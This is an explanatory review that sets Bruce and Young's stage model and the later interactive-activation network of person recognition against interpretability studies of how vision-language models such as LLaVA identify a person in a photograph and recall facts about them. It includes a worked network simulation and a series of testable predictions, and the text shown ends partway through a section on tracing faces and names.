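# Person-recognition theories from psychology as hypotheses for how vision-language models identify people and recall facts about them

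## How a vision-language model answers a question about a person in a photograph

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Many VLMs can name a well-known person from a photograph and supply facts about them, such as their occupation or place of birth. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have begun to trace the steps between seeing the face and recalling the fact. Psychologists have proposed such steps for humans since the 1980s. No published study appears to test their theories directly against a VLM's internal workings, so most of the evidence for a comparison comes from experiments run for other purposes.

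In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about the actor Robin Williams in two versions. The written version is "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" The visual version pairs his photograph with "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" Both require the same stored fact and differ only in how they indicate the person. The dataset gives Marsha Garces as the answer, following the public database Wikidata. Williams married three times, and the dataset can accept several correct answers in such cases.

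When a question comes with a photograph instead of a name, the model has to identify the person before it can recall anything about them, so a wrong answer could come from either step. Cohen and colleagues first ask the model to name the person and continue only with those it names correctly. They also leave out questions that the picture alone would answer, such as eye colour, though they acknowledge that a national team shirt can still reveal an athlete's native language. Even with these precautions, models often answer less accurately from the picture than from the name.

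### From the photograph to the decoder

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple design. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes it in detail. The system pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, which divides the picture into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. A projector, here a small two-layer network, then converts each of the 576 vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called image tokens.

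A tokenizer separately splits the question into words and fragments of words, each of which gets its own vector. The decoder, the language-model part of the VLM, receives the image tokens followed by the question tokens as a single sequence and processes it in a stack of layers. It then computes a probability for every possible next token from the last position in the final layer. If the first token of "Marsha" has the highest probability, the system adds it to the sequence and runs the decoder again for the next token.

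Other models vary this process. InternVL-3.5 merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one. Its decoder receives a thumbnail of the whole picture and larger views of its parts, each as 256 tokens.

The written question gives the name in a few consecutive tokens, whereas the visual question contains no name and the evidence about Williams is spread over the patches his face covers. There is some dispute about what these patch positions contain. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with the representations that language models form while reading a large collection of captions. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers they studied, an automated judge found a fitting description for 68% of the image tokens, compared with 32% and 24% for two older methods. At the input and in the early layers, the image tokens most resembled text from the middle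 layers of the language model. An image token thus seems to enter the decoder in a state that a word reaches only after some processing. However, the judge checked visible content, such as a building with many storeys. A token that indicated only "man" or "beard" would presumably have passed, so the 68% figure is little evidence that the tokens reveal whose face it is.

LLaVA-1.5 is an adapter model, meaning its developers attached a vision encoder to an already trained language model. Krojer and colleagues built adapter models by training only the projector that connects the two parts, using captioned images, and left the encoder and language model unchanged. Another model scored the captions from their nine combinations of encoder and language model at 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for the fully trained Qwen2-VL. In a VLM of this kind, anything the language model can supply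 about Williams's marriages must come from its earlier training on text.

Natively multimodal models, such as Gemma 3, are trained on images and text together from the beginning. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes another design, in which the language model receives the encoder's output through additional cross-attention blocks. These categories overlap in practice. Qwen2.5-VL is built as an adapter model, but its developers trained it on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data, and Venhoff and colleagues found that in some respects it behaves more like Gemma 3 than like LLaVA.

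### Inside a decoder layer

At every position the decoder keeps a vector, and each layer updates it by addition. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the state $h$ of position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

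Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes how much a position should take from other positions and which information to move. In LLaVA, a position cannot use information from later in the sequence. The image comes before the question, so the computation at the image positions is the same whether the user asks about a spouse or a birthplace. Only later positions can select the information needed to answer the question.

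The MLP transforms each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons measures how strongly a certain pattern is present in the state and adds an output vector in proportion. For this reason, several researchers have compared the MLP to a memory that stores values under keys. On that view, neurons that detect a representation of Robin Williams could add information that marks him as an actor or as American.

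### Methods for studying internal activity

Researchers need different experiments to show that a layer contains a person's identity, that the model uses it there, and that the model stores it there. Most of these experiments require full access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes largely from open models of modest size, and the leading commercial systems may work differently.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity. To find the layer at which Williams becomes recognisable, a researcher could record the activity at the image positions for many photographs of him and other actors, train one probe per layer to tell the people apart, and test it on new photographs. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes layer by layer, but to distinguish 50 categories from the ImageNet image collection rather than individual people. High accuracy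 at layer 10 would mean that the information is present there in a form a simple classifier can detect, but not necessarily that the model uses it to answer. Low accuracy would not show that the information is absent, because it may be in a form the probe cannot detect.

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on the photograph of Williams and saves the activity at the image positions in layer 10, then runs it on a photograph of LeBron James and overwrites the activity at the same positions. If the model now names Marsha Garces as the spouse, the copied activity was enough to carry Williams's identity into the second run. Cohen and colleagues made this kind of swap while asking the model to name the person. A patch can only reveal components that treat the two inputs differently, so swapping Williams with another married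 actor would miss any components that process both men in the same way.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one shows which components are sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse shows which are necessary for it. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only for necessity may conclude that neither plays a part.

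Causal tracing applies such restorations systematically across a network. Meng and colleagues, who developed it for facts in language models, compare three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "Robin Williams" and answers correctly. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the name, so that the model tends to stop answering correctly. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore the clean state at one position and layer. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of the right answer after restoration minus its probability in the corrupted run. With a photograph, the researcher can corrupt the image instead. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) replace the photograph with a picture of another person and keep the question the same. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different corruption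 methods and measures of success can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Ablation means removing a component's activity, or replacing it with an uninformative average, and measuring the damage. For the photograph of Williams, one could overwrite the image tokens that cover his face. Schaumlöffel and colleagues did this with everyday objects. When they replaced the tokens over an object, about 8% of the image, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 listed the object correctly in 19% of cases, down from 58%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left accuracy at 57%. This comparison is important because damage alone may only show that the intervention put the network into an unusual state. A lack of damage can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when the usual ones fail, which makes the usual ones look less important than they are.

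None of this establishes where a model stores a fact. A layer may be indispensable because it passes on information that originates elsewhere. To address this, Ko and colleagues transplanted weights, the parameters that are set in training and, unlike activity, persist from one run to the next. They trained a VLM on a set of personal profiles, then moved some of its weights into a copy that had not been trained on the profiles. MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what MLP and attention weights restored together, and attention weights alone restored 58%. The shares overlap, but the larger one lies in the MLPs. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) applies a related test to text-only models and identifies two pathways by which they retrieve newly learned relations. Both tests need a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. No such copy is likely to exist for someone as famous as Williams,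 who appears throughout a model's original training.

Tracing also does not indicate where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in the language model GPT-J and then tried to overwrite each one at various layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

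### How text-only models recall a fact

Researchers have studied text-only questions, such as the written one about Williams, for longer than questions about images. The standard account goes back to Meng and colleagues, who traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. They found the strong effects they expected at the last position of the prompt, shortly before the answer. They also found an earlier site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. There the MLPs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 percentage points, against 1.6 for attention, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs retrieve properties of the named subject and that attention later copies these to the last position.

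*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides the recall of a fact into three steps. In its account of the prompt "The spouse of Robin Williams is", early MLPs first add many associated facts to the model's internal state at "Williams". Attention then carries the relation, "spouse", to the last position. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract one fact from the state at "Williams".

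Each step has its own evidence. To observe enrichment, Geva and colleagues translated the state at the end of a name into its highest-scoring vocabulary items. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired", even though the prompt need not have mentioned them. In GPT-2, switching off the early MLPs at the name reduced the share of such related words by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. To test the other steps, they blocked attention from the last position to selected parts of the prompt. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words lowered it by 35 to 45% at earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the name. In 68% of the queries, the correct answer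 was the top word in at least one attention update to the last position. In the other queries, extraction must happen differently or in a form that the translation into words does not capture.

Later work has kept this outline but found that most of its parts are more complicated. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises findings that models recall facts by summing contributions from several mechanisms, so the route just described is one of several. The roles of MLPs and attention also differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and LLaMA models but found that early attention contributes more in Qwen-based models.

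These results may conflict less than they seem to. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a different type of model, which fills in masked words, and finds that attention in the first layer and the MLPs just above it work jointly. Restoring both gave a score of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the MLPs alone and 0.24 for the attention layer alone. Attention may assemble the name from its pieces, and the MLPs may then respond to the whole name. If so, an experiment could show an effect from either of them.

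Researchers disagree more sharply about how concentrated the process is. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for entity cells, single MLP neurons that respond selectively to one entity (a particular person, place or thing) and help the model retrieve facts about it. In one test, they asked Qwen2.5-7B "Who is the spouse of X?", replaced X with an average over many entities, and activated the neuron they had linked to Barack Obama. For questions the model could answer when given the real name, activating the matching neuron put a correct answer among the top five candidates in 63% of cases, compared with 2% for another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models they tried.

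Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, find that retrieval is much more spread out. They looked for the smallest set of layers through which a name must pass before a model can give a particular fact. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this set usually contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and in about 80% of cases a second set was also sufficient. It remains unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives in an undisturbed run. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". The two findings are arguably compatible, since a single neuron may open access to a person while retrieving any one fact still takes many layers. Another result is harder to reconcile with accounts in which identification comes first. Hochman and colleagues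 could read the full name back out of the model's state along the main path in only 13% of cases for LLaMA and 9% for Qwen. Their method may miss identities that the model holds in another form, but retrieval evidently does not depend on an identity that the method can detect.

The original outline is still the natural starting point for VLMs. Venhoff and colleagues found its two sites, early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last position, in all the language models they tested. An adapter model therefore starts with a mechanism for answering the written question about Williams. A photograph doesn't contain the last token of his name for the early layers to process, so the model has to identify him at the image positions, or at later ones, before it can name his spouse.

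## The stage models of person recognition and what they predict

In 1986 the psychologists Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young published a model that divides the recognition of a familiar person into components that each do one job and pass the result to the next. Most later theories of human face recognition build on it or react to it. Young (2018), in *Faces, people and the brain*, calls the design "rather baroque" and describes it as a first attempt to map the subject that has held up surprisingly well.

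### From the face to the name

Suppose someone looks at the photograph of Robin Williams. The first component, structural encoding, turns the image into descriptions of the face. Some of these depend on angle and expression. Others leave out expression, so they are roughly the same whether Williams is smiling or frowning.

The expression-free descriptions go to the face recognition units. Each unit is the stored description of one known face, and it becomes more active the more closely the face in view resembles it. Someone who has never seen Williams has no unit for him. Young traces the idea to John Morton's logogen model of word recognition, in which each familiar word has a unit that gathers evidence for it.

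A face recognition unit activates the person's identity node. Each known person has one node, which a voice or a written name can also activate. The node gives access to what the observer knows about the person, for example that Williams was an actor. Name generation comes last. The model has no direct path from the face to the name, so an observer has to know who someone is before retrieving their name.

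Bruce and Young proposed separate paths for identity, facial expressions and the lip movements of speech. They reasoned that people must recognise a familiar person whatever their expression, and recognise fear on anyone's face. Young adds that photographic negatives make it very hard to tell who someone is but have little effect on judgements of expression. The model also has a separate path for unfamiliar faces, which people would use to compare two photographs of a stranger.

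Later research has made these divisions less clear. In *The social-sensory interface*, Freeman, Johnson and colleagues (2012) review experiments in which people found it hard to judge one aspect of a face while ignoring another, such as identity and emotion or sex and age. They also discuss a proposal that a single code with many dimensions serves all these judgements. Young accepts that the 1986 paper's clean split between identity and expression partly misrepresented the evidence from brain injury. None of this changes the order of the steps on the identity path.

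### Everyday errors as evidence for the order

The main evidence for that order came from mistakes. If recognition happens in steps, it should sometimes stop partway, leaving the observer with only the results of the earlier steps. In 1985 Andrew Young, Dennis Hay and Andrew Ellis published a diary study of such failures. *A Diary Study of Face Recognition*, a teaching summary from Psychology Explains the World, gives its design and counts. Twenty-two people at Lancaster University, half of them women, recorded every error or difficulty in recognising someone as soon as they could after it happened. They noted how well they knew the person, what they could not recall and how the incident ended. The researchers treated the first week as training and excluded its 140 records. The next seven weeks produced 922 records.

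| What happened | Incidents | Interpretation on the stage account |
|---|---|---|
| One person mistaken for another | 314 | The unit for the wrong face responded |
| Person seemed familiar, nothing more came to mind | 233 | Recognition stopped before the facts |
| Some details came to mind, but not all (typically not the name) | 190 | Recognition stopped before the name |
| Familiar person not recognised | 114 | Recognition stopped before familiarity |
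| Unsure whether it was a particular person | 35 | The match remained undecided |
| Wrong name given | 9 | Name generation failed |
| Familiar person taken for a lookalike | 4 | The observer rejected a correct match |
| Other | 23 | |

The 233 cases of familiarity alone and the 190 of incomplete recall are the most important for the theory. In the first group, a diarist might find a voice familiar but have no idea whose it was. In the second, diarists could often give the person's occupation or say where they had last seen them. No category covers the reverse case, in which someone correctly names a face but knows nothing else about the person.

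Hay, Young and Ellis later used the method in the laboratory, in *Routes through the Face Recognition System* (1991). Participants saw famous and unfamiliar faces, said whether each was familiar, and then tried to recall facts about the person and the person's name. The stage model allows only some combinations of success and failure in this task, and only those combinations occurred in the first experiment.

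The diary study is limited because its participants were volunteers, mostly students, who could report only the errors they noticed. Itoh, Miura and Shimane (2023), in *A descriptive study on misidentifications of a person as a familiar person*, point out that the diarists made almost one report per person per day, which may have changed how they looked at people. In their own study of 121 people, those who paid more attention to others than usual reported misidentifications at about twice the rate of the rest. Itoh and colleagues repeated only the part of the diary about mistaken identity, so their results don't test the order of the steps. The people their participants confused were less alike in face than in build and clothing. In the original diary, misidentifications were the largest category, and in 272 of the 314 cases the diarist had taken a stranger for an acquaintance, often in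 poor viewing conditions. Many of these mistakes may therefore have had little to do with face recognition units.

The errors also don't establish that recognition happens in stages, because a single process could produce them. Suppose that seeing a face starts a process that gradually gathers information, and that a feeling of familiarity needs a little of it, an occupation more, and a name the most. That process would also leave people with familiarity but no facts, or facts but no name, and hardly ever with a name alone. The errors therefore show which kinds of knowledge people can have without the others, but not that a separate component supplies each kind.

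### The network version

In *Understanding face recognition with an interactive activation model*, Burton, Bruce and Johnston (1990) turned the 1986 diagram into a working simulation. It consists of simple units that each stand for one face, one person or one fact. Units of the same kind form a pool and inhibit one another, so a strongly active unit suppresses its competitors. Links between pools are excitatory and run in both directions, so Williams's face recognition unit and his identity node raise each other's activation.

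*From pixels to people*, a later account by Burton, Bruce and Hancock, describes the network with a route for written names. Names have their own recognition units, which link to the same identity nodes as the face units do. The two sets of units are deliberately separate, because people can know one without the other. Most people know Charles Dickens's name and a good deal about him but could not pick out his face, and they may recognise someone from the bus queue every morning without ever learning their name.

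The network changes the older model in two ways that matter for the comparison with VLMs. First, familiarity now arises at the identity nodes, so a person seems familiar when any of these nodes reaches a fixed threshold, whether a face or a name activated it. Second, the facts move out of the identity nodes and into a pool of semantic units. Every actor the observer knows of is linked to the same "actor" unit, and the fact that Williams was an actor is stored only in the link between his node and that unit. Cutting the link would remove this fact about Williams alone, whereas deleting the unit would remove it for every actor.

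In Burton and colleagues' network, facts have no excitatory links to one another and influence each other only through the people who share them. Burton and colleagues give two examples of the problems such links would cause. If "actor" and "comedian" excited each other, both would stay active after a picture of Prince Charles replaced one of Bob Hope. A picture of Richard Burton would also activate "comedian", although he wasn't one.

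The 1990 simulation started at the face recognition units and could not process a picture. *From pixels to people* adds a front end that can. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, and principal components analysis, a statistical method, can summarise it as a weighted sum of standard patterns. Researchers have used as few as 50 weights per face. The front end does the job of a VLM's vision encoder. It can handle changes of expression but not viewpoint, unless it stores different views separately. The theory defines a face recognition unit as something that responds to any recognisable view, so this ability is an assumption built into the network, which doesn't explain how it arises.

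### A worked example

The network runs in cycles. On each cycle every unit adds up its input, and then all units change their activation together. *Interactive Activation and Competition*, a textbook chapter on networks of this type, gives the rules. The net input to unit $i$ is

$$\text{net}_i = 0.4\,e_i + 0.1\sum_j w_{ij}\,[a_j]^+$$

where $e_i$ is input from outside the network, $a_j$ is the activation of another unit and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from it. The term $[a_j]^+$ equals $a_j$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a unit affects others only while its activation is above zero. The change in activation is then

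$$\Delta a_i = \begin{cases}(\text{max} - a_i)\,\text{net}_i - \text{decay}\,(a_i - \text{rest}) & \text{if } \text{net}_i > 0\\[4pt](a_i - \text{min})\,\text{net}_i - \text{decay}\,(a_i - \text{rest}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Positive input pushes a unit's activation towards its maximum, and negative input pushes it towards its minimum. The same input has a smaller effect as the activation gets closer to the limit. Decay pulls the activation back towards its resting level. Burton and colleagues set the maximum to 1.0, the minimum to −0.2, the resting level to −0.1 and the decay to 0.1. Links between pools have a strength of 1.0, and links within a pool have a strength of −0.8. Burton and colleagues list the factor of 0.1 for excitation only, but the example below also applies it to inhibition, as the textbook chapter does.

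An example network has five units. Robin Williams and Tom Hanks each have a face recognition unit and an identity node, and a semantic unit for "actor" is linked to both identity nodes. Every unit starts at −0.1. Williams's face appears and stays in view, so his face recognition unit receives an outside input of 1 on every cycle.

On the first cycle, the net input to this unit is 0.4, so its activation rises by (1.0 + 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.44 to 0.34. No other unit changes, because none has received input yet. On the second cycle, the face unit sends 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034 to Williams's identity node, which rises by 1.1 × 0.034, or about 0.037, to −0.063. Later cycles work the same way.

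| Cycle | Williams's face unit | Williams's identity node | "Actor" | Hanks's identity node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.340 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.560 | −0.063 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 0.670 | −0.007 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 4 | 0.725 | 0.051 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 5 | 0.754 | 0.105 | −0.094 | −0.100 |
| 8 | 0.783 | 0.226 | −0.051 | −0.104 |
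| 11 | 0.790 | 0.296 | 0.006 | −0.108 |
| Settled | 0.799 | 0.462 | 0.248 | −0.111 |

Activation spreads in the order of the 1986 stages, but the stages overlap. The identity node starts to influence "actor" while the identity node's own activation is still far from its final level. With a threshold of 0.2, the network would signal familiarity on the eighth cycle and retrieve the occupation about twenty cycles later. If the link to "actor" were missing, the identity node would still settle at about 0.39, well above the threshold, and the network would signal that Williams is familiar without retrieving any facts.

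Hanks's identity node ends slightly below its resting level because the inhibition from Williams's node is stronger than the excitation from "actor". The network was built partly to explain semantic priming, such as people recognising Oliver Hardy's face faster if they have just seen Stan Laurel's. In the network, Laurel's node activates his facts, which partly activate Hardy's node in advance because the two men share many facts. One shared occupation is too little to prime Hanks's node under the settings used here. With three shared facts, his node would settle at about −0.08, above its resting level, and would need less input to reach the threshold.

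Semantic priming fades quickly and works between faces and names, as expected if it arises at a node that both can activate. In repetition priming, seeing a face speeds up recognition of the same face twenty minutes or more later, but it doesn't speed up recognition of the written name. Burton and colleagues attribute this to a lasting strengthening of the link between the face unit and the identity node. A VLM's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, so only short-lived semantic priming could have a close counterpart in a VLM.

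Burton and colleagues assume only that more cycles mean a slower response, not that each cycle takes a fixed amount of time. The network can therefore predict which of two responses comes first but not by how much. In *Understanding Person Acquisition using an Interactive Activation and Competition Network*, Stevenage and Lewis write that the findings it can reproduce include the different times people need to make decisions about familiarity, occupation and name.

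### Three rival accounts

A VLM could behave as the stage models predict just because its network is built in layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, and the vision encoder finishes before the decoder begins. Information about the face would therefore appear earlier than facts about the person, even in a VLM with nothing like an identity node.

The separate-circuits account holds that a VLM has one set of components that leads from faces to facts and another that leads from names to facts. The two sets might lie in the same layers but share few components. A related position in human psychology is the "distributed-only" view, in which faces, voices and other kinds of information interact directly. *Effects of Faces and Voices on the Encoding of Biographic Information* (Fransson, Corrow and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this view with theories that have a central hub for each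 person.

On the enrichment account, the model's internal state gathers attributes layer by layer, such as "man", "American", "actor" and "comedian", until they describe only one person. There is no identity node and no moment of identification. This account fits well with Geva and colleagues' finding that early MLPs add related facts at the position of a name, and with the difficulty Hochman and colleagues had in reading the full name out of the model's state while it retrieved a fact.

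### Six predictions

The predictions below follow from the 1986 model, the network, or both, and have not yet been tested directly on VLMs. Each is useful only where a rival account predicts a different result.

1. Faces and names enter by separate routes. In a VLM this is partly true by design, because a photograph goes through the vision encoder and a written name through the tokenizer. The architectural account therefore predicts it equally well. It would be more informative to find a component that responds to Williams in many different photographs but not to his written name. That would be the equivalent of a face recognition unit, and nothing about a layered network requires one to form.

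2. The routes meet in one identity representation. The separate-circuits account denies this, and activation patching can test it: internal activity taken from a run with the photograph should be able to replace the activity that the name produces. The enrichment account is harder to exclude. A photograph of Williams and his written name could produce similar activity simply because both suggest an American comic actor. A convincing test would have to separate him from other people who fit that description, and a match that disappeared in this comparison would be evidence of shared attributes only.

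3. A model can signal familiarity without facts or a name. In the worked example, familiarity depends on the identity node alone. Psychologists disagree about this point. Fransson and colleagues note that familiarity could arise either at the identity node or earlier, at the recognition units for each kind of input. If it arises at the node, a VLM should have one signal for "known person" that works for both faces and names. If it arises earlier, each route should have its own. On the enrichment account, familiarity is nothing more than a weak form of factual knowledge, so it should disappear when the facts do.

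4. Once the model has reached an identity, the same facts are available by either route. If the first unit in the example stood for Williams's name instead of his face, every number in the table would be the same. At first sight the results of Cohen and colleagues contradict this, since VLMs often answer less accurately from a picture even when they can name the person in it. However, the network allows for a weaker signal from one route. Halving the outside input lowers the final activation of "actor" from 0.25 to 0.23, and it would lower other facts about Williams in a similar way. The prediction therefore fails only if some facts are lost from the picture while others, equally easy to recall from the name, remain. The separate-circuits account allows for exactly that pattern.

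5. Facts do not depend on the name, names come after facts, and links run both ways. These three claims have different origins. In both models a person can recall what Williams did for a living without recalling what he was called. The claim that names come last belongs to the 1986 model, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate about where names belong in the network. Fransson and colleagues mention theories that treat a name as one more biographical fact. Two-way links are a feature of the network, and here the architecture of a VLM points in the opposite direction. Information moves only upwards through the layers in a single pass, so a model would have to learn the path from Williams to his spouse and the path from the spouse to Williams separately. The order of names and facts is a better test, because layers alone don't determine which of them a model retrieves first.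 An adapter model could fail it badly, since its language model learned about people from text in which the name was usually the starting point.

6. Damage at each stage gives its own pattern of loss. Without the face recognition units, a model should fail on photographs and still answer questions that give the name. Without the identity node, it should fail on both. Damage between the node and the semantic units should leave familiarity without facts, and damage to name generation should leave facts without a name. Human patients show some of this variety. Gainotti (2025), in *Modality-Specific and Multimodal 'Associative' Forms of Face and Voice Recognition Disorders*, reviewed 22 people with damage to the right anterior temporal lobe and found some who had lost the recognition of faces or voices alone, and others who had lost both. The enrichment account predicts a more gradual decline,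 in which damage anywhere along the path weakens many facts a little. If the separate-circuits account is correct, no small intervention should remove one person from both routes at once. Damage to an early layer is poor evidence on any account, because everything that comes after it suffers. The most informative result would be a selective loss, such as a VLM that no longer recognises Williams in photographs but still gives his spouse when the question contains his name.

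## From a face to an identity

The first prediction is that faces and names enter by separate routes. A VLM takes in images and text separately by design, so the prediction is informative only inside the decoder, where the photograph of Robin Williams and his written name pass through the same layers and could share every component. For the prediction to hold, the model must rely on different components there for the photograph and the name, and some of those components must respond specifically to Williams's face.

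### Recognition and recall in POPVQA

The most detailed evidence on photographs comes from Cohen and colleagues, who first posted their study in December 2024 and worked mainly with LLaVA models. Their dataset, POPVQA, pairs 15,395 Wikidata entities with images. Celebrities make up 63.6% of it, landmarks 18%, famous paintings 14.6% and brand logos 3.8%. They chose entities with frequently viewed pages because models are more likely to recognise them. They then used Wikidata entries to create at least two questions about each entity.

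Every model failed to name most of the subjects. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified 925 entities, or 6%, and Qwen2-VL, the best of the five models, identified 3,143, or 20%. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers per entity, counting only the entities that each model identified. The differences are as Cohen and colleagues report them. LLaVA-MORE combines a newer language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with either CLIP or SigLIP, both of which are vision encoders trained on images and text.

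| Model | Entities identified | Correct from picture | Correct from name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP | 844 | 21.6 | 37.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1 | 37.7 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 4.3 |

Cohen and colleagues attribute Qwen2-VL's small gap to newer training methods that also adjust the vision encoder. But each row covers a different set of entities, and Qwen2-VL's row includes many that the other models could not name, so the models can be compared only approximately.

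When asked for the subject's spouse, parent, sibling or child, vision-language models often answered with the subject's own name. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the identity reaches the later positions when too few layers remain to look up the fact. The mistake also shows that the models identify people even when the question doesn't ask for a name, which fits the stage models, where identification comes before recall.

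### When the decoder identifies the subject

To find out when this happens, Cohen and colleagues copied the image activity from one run into another, for example from a photograph of LeBron James into the run on Williams, and repeated the swap at different layers. After an early swap the model should answer "LeBron James", because the later positions have yet to receive most of their information from the image, while after a late swap it should answer "Robin Williams", because they already have that information from the original photograph. The crossover is the layer at which the answer changes from the injected person to the original one.

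In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the crossover came abruptly at layer 20. It came at layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and at layer 24 in LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, where the change was more gradual. Swaps after layer 25 did not affect the answer. Swaps between different types of entity gave almost the same curve in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In these swaps, the model always answered with the injected entity up to layer 14. For example, replacing a photograph of James with the Spotify logo made it answer "Spotify". The information that later positions received after the swap overrode anything they had received about James in the first 13 layers.

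Blocking attention gave similar results. When Cohen and colleagues stopped the later positions of LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to the image in the last third of the layers, the answers hardly changed. When they blocked the whole second half, identification collapsed, with the sharpest change between layers 15 and 20. Blocking from the first layer upwards degraded the answers gradually. With the first ten or so layers blocked, the model still named James. With about 19 blocked, it described a man in a yellow shirt holding a basketball who "appears to be a basketball player". For Donald Trump, the name disappeared after about five blocked layers, and the model described only a man at a microphone, perhaps a politician.

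An occupation without a name looks like the incomplete recognition in the diary study. The enrichment account also predicts it when a person's attributes do not yet single out one individual. The simplest explanation is that the model inferred the occupation from the basketball or the microphone in the picture. Neither example is enough to distinguish these explanations.

The crossover gives only an upper limit on the layer at which the identity first appears. The later positions of LLaVA-1.5-7B contain it by layer 20, but the image positions may have contained it much earlier. To test this, Cohen and colleagues froze the image positions, copying their activity from one layer unchanged into the following layers, up to layer 20. The later positions could still use the image information, but the decoder could no longer process it further at the image positions. If Williams is already identifiable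 at layer 5, freezing from layer 5 should do little harm to identification.

LLaVA-1.5-7B identified more entities with nearly every additional layer of processing. The LLaVA-MORE variants reached the same results with four to ten fewer layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B matched them only when freezing began at layer 13. With the image positions frozen from layer 0, the SigLIP variant still identified almost half of its entities and the CLIP variant over 30%. For those entities, the output of the vision encoder and projector was sufficient without further processing at the image positions. The two variants have the same language model, so the choice of encoder evidently affects how much of the identification is left to the decoder.

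These shares could understate what the encoder provides. Upper layers normally receive states that the lower layers have transformed, so a frozen state may contain the identity in a form the upper layers cannot use. The shares are also weak evidence about faces. Only 136 of the 660 entities that the SigLIP variant recognised were celebrities, while 237 were brands, whose logos often include the written name. Cohen and colleagues did not break down the freezing results by entity type, so the half that survived freezing may include few people.

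Cohen and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between questions using a name and questions using a picture was larger for entities the model identified early, meaning those it still identified after freezing before layer 5. In the CLIP variant the gap was 18.2 points for early entities and 15.4 for late ones, and in the SigLIP variant it was 18.3 and 17.0. If late identification caused the poorer factual answers to picture questions, the gap should have been smaller for early entities. Accuracy was higher for early entities on both kinds of question, which suggests that models recognise sooner the entities they know more about. An identity can thus be available early at the image positions without the later positions using it any sooner.

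### Names in early layers, photographs in later ones

Cohen and colleagues applied these interventions only to pictures. In August 2026, Ko and colleagues traced pictures and names separately through the same model, which makes their study the most direct test of the first prediction. They had trained the model on profiles of invented people, each with a face image and facts such as a place of residence. To corrupt a run, they swapped the photograph for another person's in questions such as "Where does this person live?", or swapped the name for another in questions that contained one. They then restored the original output of one component at one layer for a whole group of positions at once, such as all the image tokens or the complete name.

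An answer such as a city may take several tokens, so they scored each run by the log-probability of the whole correct answer $a$, given the image $I$ and the question $q$:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, q)$$

The indirect effect is then the gain in $S$ from restoring a component.

The MLPs had their largest effects at the name itself in layers 0 to 5 when the question used a name, and at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 when it used a photograph. For both kinds of question, attention mattered most at the last position in the middle and later layers, as in the standard account of text-only recall.

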